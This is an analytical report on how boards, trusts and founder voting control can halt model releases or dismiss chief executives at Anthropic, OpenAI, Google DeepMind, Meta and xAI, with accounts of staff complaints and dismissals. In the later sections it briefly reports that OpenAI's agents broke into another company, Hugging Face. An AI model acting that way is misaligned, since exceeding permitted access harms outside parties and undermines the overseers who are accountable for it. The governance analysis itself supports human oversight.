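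The court also held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a company's most important safety risks. Blue Bell's board allegedly had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report on food safety. The ruling gives directors of a Delaware AI developer a strong reason to want a reporting route that doesn't depend on management's goodwill, although a court might accept a fairly basic one.

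### The 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware made it harder to challenge the independence of directors at listed companies. It amended section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If the board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, the law now presumes that she is disinterested in a transaction to which she isn't a party. To rebut that presumption, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does.

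Under the amendments, a nomination by an interested person is also not, by itself, evidence against a director. A shareholder therefore can't defeat the presumption just by showing that the chief executive nominated the director. This rule is in some tension with the research on directors whom chief executives recommend, although a general tendency doesn't prove that a particular director is biased.

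Friendship and gratitude can still count against a director's independence, because the law's definition of a material relationship isn't limited to family and money. But the shareholder now has to produce more detailed facts at the start of a case, when the evidence is often in the company's files. The presumption covers only directors of companies with listed shares, so it would not have applied to Blue Bell, which wasn't listed, and doesn't help directors of a privately held AI developer.

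The amendments' effect on a safety case is less clear. A chief executive's pay package is plainly a transaction in which he has an interest, but a model release may not be one, even if it makes him richer. If shareholders sued over a catastrophe the board failed to prevent, lawyers could dispute whether the presumption applied.

Companies may also be able to limit whose independence a court examines. An article in The Corporate Governance Advisor (2025) proposes that a company's charter create a standing committee of independent directors with sole authority over shareholders' demands to sue. A court would then assess only the committee members' independence, not the whole board's. If the chief executive had influenced who sat on the committee, those few appointments could matter more than who held most of the board's seats.

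## Who appoints the directors at each developer, and what the board can stop

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given most or all board appointments to a separate body that they designed to put the company's mission first. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls its shareholder vote, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes, though neither is chief executive.

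### Who sits on Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors to four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and can remove them. Its authority comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic value and generally carries no other votes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

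The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each board seat in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

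The empty seat left the trust's directors without a majority. With all seven seats filled, they can outvote the others by four to three, but with six directors the board could split evenly. Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie himself, unless his interest in the launch counted as a conflict.

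A vote to dismiss him would have gone differently because he has a clear conflict of interest. If he had abstained, the trust's three directors could have outvoted the remaining two. Anthropic had to change its charter again for the listing, so the tie-break rule may no longer apply, but the trust still gives up its majority if it leaves a seat empty.

### What the listing gave the founders

Anthropic's founders had no special voting power before the listing. The Information reported the plan to give them such power in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which appeared before Anthropic published its prospectus. The first confidential draft of the prospectus left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. A later draft added a single Class F share for the founders.

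That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore fill those three seats, including Dario Amodei's. Anthropic created five classes of stock. Investors in the listing bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, so a large partner that wants a model released can't vote for directors who agree. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

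Founder LLC holds the Class F share, which has no expiry date, and its members are the seven co-founders. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone. Any four founders are enough, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, isn't a member. If the members can't agree, the share is voted in proportion to everyone else's votes, which could matter once a departure leaves an even number of founders.

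The other five founders could formally outvote the two Amodeis and take away Dario Amodei's board seat, but they work for the company he runs. Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* lists their jobs, which include buying computing power, overseeing large-scale training and leading research. Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder gets one vote in Founder LLC, which suggests that a founder who leaves loses it. If so, a chief executive who could push out a colleague could also remove a vote against him, and he could lose his own vote if the board dismissed him.

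The founders' shares also give them similar interests. Their combined holdings, roughly 9% of the company, were worth about $138.9 billion at the offer price. These ordinary shares also carry votes, so by a rough calculation the founders can cast about 55% of the general vote. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they would personally lose less if the share price fell, but the charities would bear the loss on the pledged shares.

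*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this structure with those of other companies, including the New York Times, where a family trust elects about 70% of the directors through a separate class of stock. Anthropic's trust has similar power over the board, but its trustees are not supposed to be relatives of the chief executive or to profit from the company.

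### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then, according to a company statement that loops quotes, trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Anthropic has also said that they consult the company about new members. That very probably means the chief executive, who would know the candidates in his field and have to work with whoever joined.

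Being consulted on appointments gives Dario Amodei less influence than a vote would. Research on other companies' boards still gives some reason for concern, because a person who suggests names can shape an appointment without a formal role in it. Trustees' short terms add another pressure. A trustee who wanted to confront Amodei would need the support of colleagues who will soon decide whether she stays, although he doesn't make that decision himself.

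The trust's membership has also moved away from AI research. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI, was among the first trustees. He left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, now chairs the trust. Other appointees include the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

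Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems a fair description of the trustees, but the criticism is less serious than it sounds. Their main job is to choose directors who will stand up to a chief executive when necessary, and a former judge may be good at that. Their lack of technical knowledge matters more when they have to decide whether a director has missed something. They would then need advice from someone who understands the tests and doesn't report to Dario Amodei.

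Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a say over outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, and those reviews could supply some of that advice. The advice's value to the trustees depends on whether they can talk to the reviewers without management present. The reviews are about a year apart, so they are better for finding a pattern of skipped tests than for stopping a particular release.

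### Whether the founders can override the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support. The pre-listing documents suggest how this might work but don't confirm it.

The charter itself protected the trust well. The version that loops examined had no provision allowing other shareholders to override the trust. Turning the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Delaware law also requires a board to approve most charter amendments before shareholders vote on them, so directors loyal to the trust could block an attempt to rewrite its powers.

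The weaker point is the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. Anthropic said in 2023 that the agreement's "failsafe" provisions allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It also said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power over more board seats.

With about 55% of the general vote, the founders probably couldn't reach a supermajority alone. If the threshold were 75% and the Class F share counted towards it, they would need another 20 percentage points, and employees with ordinary shares would be an obvious source. The special employee shares might matter too, since Anthropic could plausibly have given staff a separate vote on limited matters such as a change to the trust. Either arrangement would fit Mowshowitz's reading.

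Employees might take either side. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some would be reluctant to help remove its main outside check. But they also own stock, and a long delay would cost them money. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

A vote to override the trust's directors would take time to organise, so they could probably halt a single release first. But they might hesitate. A director who expects the founders and staff to dismantle the trust after a confrontation may save her objection for a more serious danger, and then struggle to decide which danger is serious enough.

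Anthropic also plans to change its board structure after the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL.com. Outside shareholders would then need longer to replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company by then. Even if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, the charter would still bind the directors to the company's public benefit purpose.

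### What Anthropic's board can stop

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (December 2023) that this would remain true after the trust had chosen most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same limit in the 2026 prospectus.

The trust still has considerable indirect power. The board can remove Dario Amodei as chief executive with the votes of four directors. If the directors the trust has appointed refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would agree. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

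The public record does not show that the trust has ever removed a director, or that the directors it appointed have tried to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If they dismissed him, he could remain a director, because the founders fill his seat. If he did, his successor would report to a board that included him and was chaired by his sister.

The board can also halt a model, because a company's board has general authority over its business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that directors may weigh the public's interests against stockholders' when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first, so a release normally goes ahead unless the directors act. The exception is a release whose justification relies so heavily on the risk from other developers' models that the board and the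 trust must both approve it. Either can then stop the release by doing nothing.

In October, the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for the company, and the trust apparently elected both. A committee of a Delaware board has only the powers that the charter or the full board gives it. If this one can only advise, its two members would need two more directors' votes to order a delay. Hastings, as the lead independent director, would probably side with them, but they would still need a fourth vote, which is another reason for the trust to keep all its seats filled.

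Daniela Amodei's roles make this harder. She is President and also chairs the board, and a chair usually sets the agenda and runs the meetings. A complaint that her brother approved an unsafe release would probably need her cooperation to get a proper hearing, unless Hastings insisted on one. She also sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq allows because it treats Anthropic as a controlled company.

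Her place on that committee gives her limited influence over who joins the board, because the trust makes the final choice for four seats whatever the committee recommends, and the founders already control the vote for the other three. Her influence would come mostly from suggesting names to the trustees, who have other jobs and may welcome a ready list.

Dario Amodei announced the November pause in model releases himself, so the pause is poor evidence about whether the board would stop a model he wanted to release.

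### OpenAI's two boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% in OpenAI Group, a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation's power over the board comes from special shares, which let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them at any time.

This power looks stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which covers only four seats. But the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every director of OpenAI Group, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director who was not also on the Group's board.

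The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, but the two boards have nearly the same members. If the Group's directors voted to let a dangerous release go ahead, nearly the same people would have to vote to dismiss themselves. Only the Foundation's directors, including Altman, vote on who succeeds them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had some power over the restructuring because they supervise charities. In October 2025 each agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. One commitment required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, not sit on OpenAI Group's board. That deadline has passed, and comparing the two published lists of directors shows whether OpenAI met it. Two such directors would still be a small minority on a board of about eight.

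Under another commitment, OpenAI Group's directors must decide questions of safety and security by considering only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' returns. A director who let a release proceed because a delay would hurt investors would break that rule. Anthropic's directors may put safety ahead of profit, but they don't have to ignore profit.

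The rule would be hard to enforce because a director can nearly always say that releasing a model serves the mission. OpenAI has often argued that people benefit from early access to its systems and that society adapts better to gradual releases. An attorney general would need minutes or messages showing that the real reason for a release was financial.

OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance. The next such change may come with a stock-market listing. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns. If the Foundation kept its power over the whole board, a listed OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, as Anthropic does,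 which would let it put executives on its nominating committee.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can halt

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's, and oversees how the whole company develops and releases models. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, it can require OpenAI to take precautions, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. No other developer has publicly given a board committee such a clear power to stop a model.

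Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the chief executive or someone he designates decides first, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The committee can review that decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it. The two documents are consistent, but they make release the default. If the committee doesn't know about a problem or can't agree on what to do, the chief executive's decision stands. Its members may well not know, because Compliance decides which employee safety concerns reach them.

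Kolter, who has chaired the committee since September 2024, has better access to information than the other members. He doesn't sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and those of its committees. He must also receive the information its directors regularly get, and additional information on safety and security. An engineer who wrote to him directly would reach someone who is senior enough to ask questions and has no duty to promote the company's sales, although OpenAI's policy doesn't name him as a recipient.

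Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and OpenAI has used it to test models. This gives him useful expertise but also a potential conflict of interest in overseeing OpenAI. He might need to step aside if a complaint concerned Gray Swan's tests.

In late 2025 the other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. All three were also directors of OpenAI Group. Altman was on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body.

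It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, one of its first reasoning models, before the release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay releases until certain protections were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. This confidentiality may make executives more willing to speak openly to the committee, but it also means employees cannot tell whether a complaint that reaches the committee is likely to change anything.

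### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At the parents of the other three developers, the people with most of the votes also founded the business.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which have ten votes each. If they agree, they can elect or remove the whole board. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has no comparable block of votes. A Google DeepMind employee with a complaint about Pichai or Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, could in principle find directors who don't depend on either man for their seats.

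The founders aren't impartial, though. Brin returned to work on Google's AI models, and The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had urged staff to work about 60 hours a week because the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun. An employee who thought the company was moving too fast would need directors who were willing to oppose Brin.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks with DeepMind's leaders, who wanted more independence through a separate legal structure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead relies on internal councils to review the response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. Council members work for the company and can't overrule its chief executive.

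In 2024 some of Alphabet's shareholders proposed adding oversight of AI to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Directors on that committee can still discuss AI as one of many risks, but the amendment would have made overseeing it part of their job.

Zuckerberg controls Meta more directly. He is both chief executive and chair, and in 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him or halt a model, but they are unlikely to try because he has the votes to replace them afterwards.

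A 2016 dispute shows how this can affect even a committee set up to be independent. Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could sell stock without losing control. The board formed a special committee to negotiate with him. Shareholders later sued and produced text messages in which a committee member, the investor Marc Andreessen, advised Zuckerberg during the talks on how to argue his case. The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. According to The Legal 500, another Meta plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control faced a challenge in the same Delaware court in late October 2026.

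Meta also pushed back for years against activist investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Shareholder proposals of this kind have almost no chance of passing without Zuckerberg's votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Since SpaceX bought it, SpaceX has been able to choose its directors. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 in a way that concentrated power with Musk, who is its chief executive. An xAI employee who disagrees with him about a release might appeal to SpaceX's board, but its directors also owe their seats to him, and rockets and satellites take up much of their attention.

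None of these three parent companies appears to have had a board committee devoted to AI safety before the White House accord of September 2026. The independent committees that Google, Meta and xAI promised in the accord would improve the flow of information. At Meta and SpaceX, however, each committee would be judging the decisions of a man who can remove its members, so it would have little independence when it most needed it.

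### Dismissing, halting and demanding documents

The table separates three powers that discussions of governance often treat as one. "No known use" means that the public record contains no example.

| Developer | Who appoints and can remove the directors? | Dismiss the chief executive | Halt a model | Demand documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four of seven seats. The founders control the vote for the other three. | The board. The trust can act only by changing its four directors. No known use. | The board. The trust must also approve releases that rely heavily on the risk from other developers' models. No known use against the chief executive's wishes. | Any director. The trust receives Risk Reports and advance notice of some decisions. |
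| OpenAI | The Foundation, for every seat. | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days. | The Safety and Security Committee or the board. The committee's chair won't say whether it has halted a release. | Any director. The committee's chair also has a right to safety information. |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they vote together, at Alphabet. | Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. No known use. | Alphabet's board. No known use. | Any Alphabet director. |
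| Meta | Zuckerberg. | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it. No known use. | The board, with the same weakness. No known use. | Any director. |
| xAI | Musk, at SpaceX. | SpaceX's board, but Musk has the votes to replace it. No known use. | SpaceX's board, with the same weakness. No known use. | Any SpaceX director. |

A single director can use the right to documents, while most board powers require a majority. Delaware law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position, and Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has a similar rule. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware judge ordered the hotel company Morgans to give a director documents about a deal, including some legal advice, that the rest of the board had withheld from him.

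A single director at any of these companies could ask which version of a model the safety team had tested. She couldn't stop the release on her own, but she could show the results to the other directors, who would then find it harder to claim they hadn't known. She would usually need an employee to tell her what to ask for.

Anthropic's trustees lack this right because they aren't directors. They get advance notice of certain events, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. For anything else, they would mostly depend on what Anthropic or the directors they elected chose to share. If management refused a director's request, the director could go to court, but even an expedited case typically takes weeks, so a release nine days away would go ahead in the meantime.

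## What happened when directors or staff challenged the chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he got his job back within five days. This is the only known case in which a frontier developer's directors removed the chief executive after senior staff complained about him to outside directors. Several people involved have since described the events under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

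### The complaint that reached OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Altman was the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Ilya Sutskever its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. The directors elected their own successors, and investors had no vote.

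Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him, according to Robertson and Lopatto's live trial coverage for The Verge. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about those concerns for about a year. In testimony from October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed sending the independent directors a 52-page memo. He said that they had asked for it, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

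Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner said that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, led to Altman's dismissal, rather than any single act. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

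This testimony establishes that two senior executives made the complaints and that the directors believed them, but not that Altman lied. Much of the memo rested on material from one colleague, which nobody had fully investigated. An advisory jury later sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That didn't settle whether Altman had lied to the directors, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's shift from charity to business.

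### Why the directors acted in secret

Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Toner had given much the same explanation for the secrecy in a 2024 podcast interview. Sutskever and Murati both worked for Altman, so asking him about the memo would probably have exposed them.

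The directors had little information of their own to compare with the memo. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her because the board was often poorly informed.

Secrecy protected the two executives but left the directors badly prepared. The directors couldn't hear Altman's answer, question many employees, or win over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Their announcement accused him of a lack of candour that had hindered the board's work, but it gave no example. Employees asked for one throughout the weekend and didn't get it.

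### How staff and investors reversed the decision

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion.

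Some of the 700 people who signed may not have trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Sutskever and Murati signed too, although their evidence had started the process of removing him. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, also exchanged texts with Altman during his removal. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

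The employees' letter said the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible position for a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but a very bad thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats under the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

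### What the outside review concluded

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

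Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the investigation had exonerated Altman. The summary is narrower, because conduct can be dishonest without requiring dismissal. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the deal that reinstated him, so a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end.

The summary says that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products did not cause the dismissal. Toner gave a slightly different account in her 2024 interview, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A personal blog post, *Disappearing Emails* by ppb1701, reports that Murati answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth about safety clearances. Both accounts could be right if the directors no longer believed what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its models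 but were not alarmed by any particular model.

The memo went directly to the right people, directors who didn't work for Altman, and he didn't see it. The directors were also protected on paper, since neither Altman nor any investor could remove them, but staff and Microsoft forced most of them out in less than a week.

The directors acted on a long written complaint, but only after Sutskever had worried for about a year, and almost all their evidence came from a small group of executives. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. A decision to delay one release might have survived, because it would not have forced every employee to choose a side.

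### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Six months later, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't say that the agreement existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the terms.

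In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about gaps in whistleblower law in a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduces. They asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism and to give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked developers not to punish anyone who went public after the other routes had failed.

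OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline that April, after promising one alongside the WilmerHale summary, but the letter's signatories also wanted reports to reach people outside management. That summer, several US senators told OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels "and to whom those channels report", in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Another senator sent a letter that August after complaints to the securities regulator that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements might illegally stop staff from reporting concerns, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

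### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI accused both men of leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

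By Aschenbrenner's account, summarised by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by China. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him much later, the reason it gave was a document he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

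His account of the warning matters more here than the argument about the leak. If his account is accurate, OpenAI disciplined an employee for writing to its own directors, and anyone who heard about it would have hesitated to do the same.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that other employees had also raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. This was a month after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, so the years of warnings may have had little to do with it.

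### The executive who opposed a launch

OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is even harder to judge from outside. She had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

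The timing of her dismissal can't show whether the company was punishing her or had found real misconduct, though people often point to timing in such cases. The company would have dismissed her at about the same time and given the same explanation either way. To tell which it was, one would need the evidence from the misconduct inquiry and the date it began.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

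In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated, with Tomek Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which promised outside evaluation, two days before the dismissals.

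At first the dismissals seemed to have no common cause, because each of the three researchers gave a different reason. Korbak posted that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The podcast host Wiblin thought the mismatch made the stated reasons look like pretexts.

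Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, later linked the three researchers' dismissals to a leak investigation. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

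The researchers have responded to most of these allegations. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse records of the attack, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal first. Wang says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to end her access to the inbox, and that she opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

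OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had violated policies more than once. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

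The leak investigation makes OpenAI's account more plausible than it first seemed, since any company might want to know who revealed the design of its newest model. But OpenAI's public statements do not accuse the three of that leak. A genuine investigation can also have a similar effect to retaliation. If investigators start with employees who talk to outside safety groups, they will mostly investigate safety staff, whatever management intended.

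Clearer rules might have prevented some of the dispute. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees should share information except in certain categories. One of these is model architecture, the subject of the leak at OpenAI. Anthropic employees can therefore know beforehand what they may not share. Korbak wants companies to write similar rules for dealing with auditors.

### Who received the researchers' letter

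On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to keep working with outside evaluators. Reports disagree about whom the letter addressed. KJZZ says OpenAI's "safety leadership", The Indian Express says the Safety and Security Committee, and Hindustan Times says the board. Financial Express gives the longest list: members of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The shorter versions all fit within that list, so it is probably correct.

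Among the letter's recipients, the committee can halt a release, while the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the managers whose decisions the letter questions. The researchers wrote to all of the recipients so they didn't have to guess which one would act. They sent the letter a week after they were dismissed, too late for anyone to review the dismissals beforehand.

Balesni says he had already discussed his proposal with a director and a senior executive over the summer. The letter claims more broadly that the researchers' contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, at least one director knew about the work, and this did not protect the researchers from dismissal. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations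 but stood by its decision to dismiss the people who wrote it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

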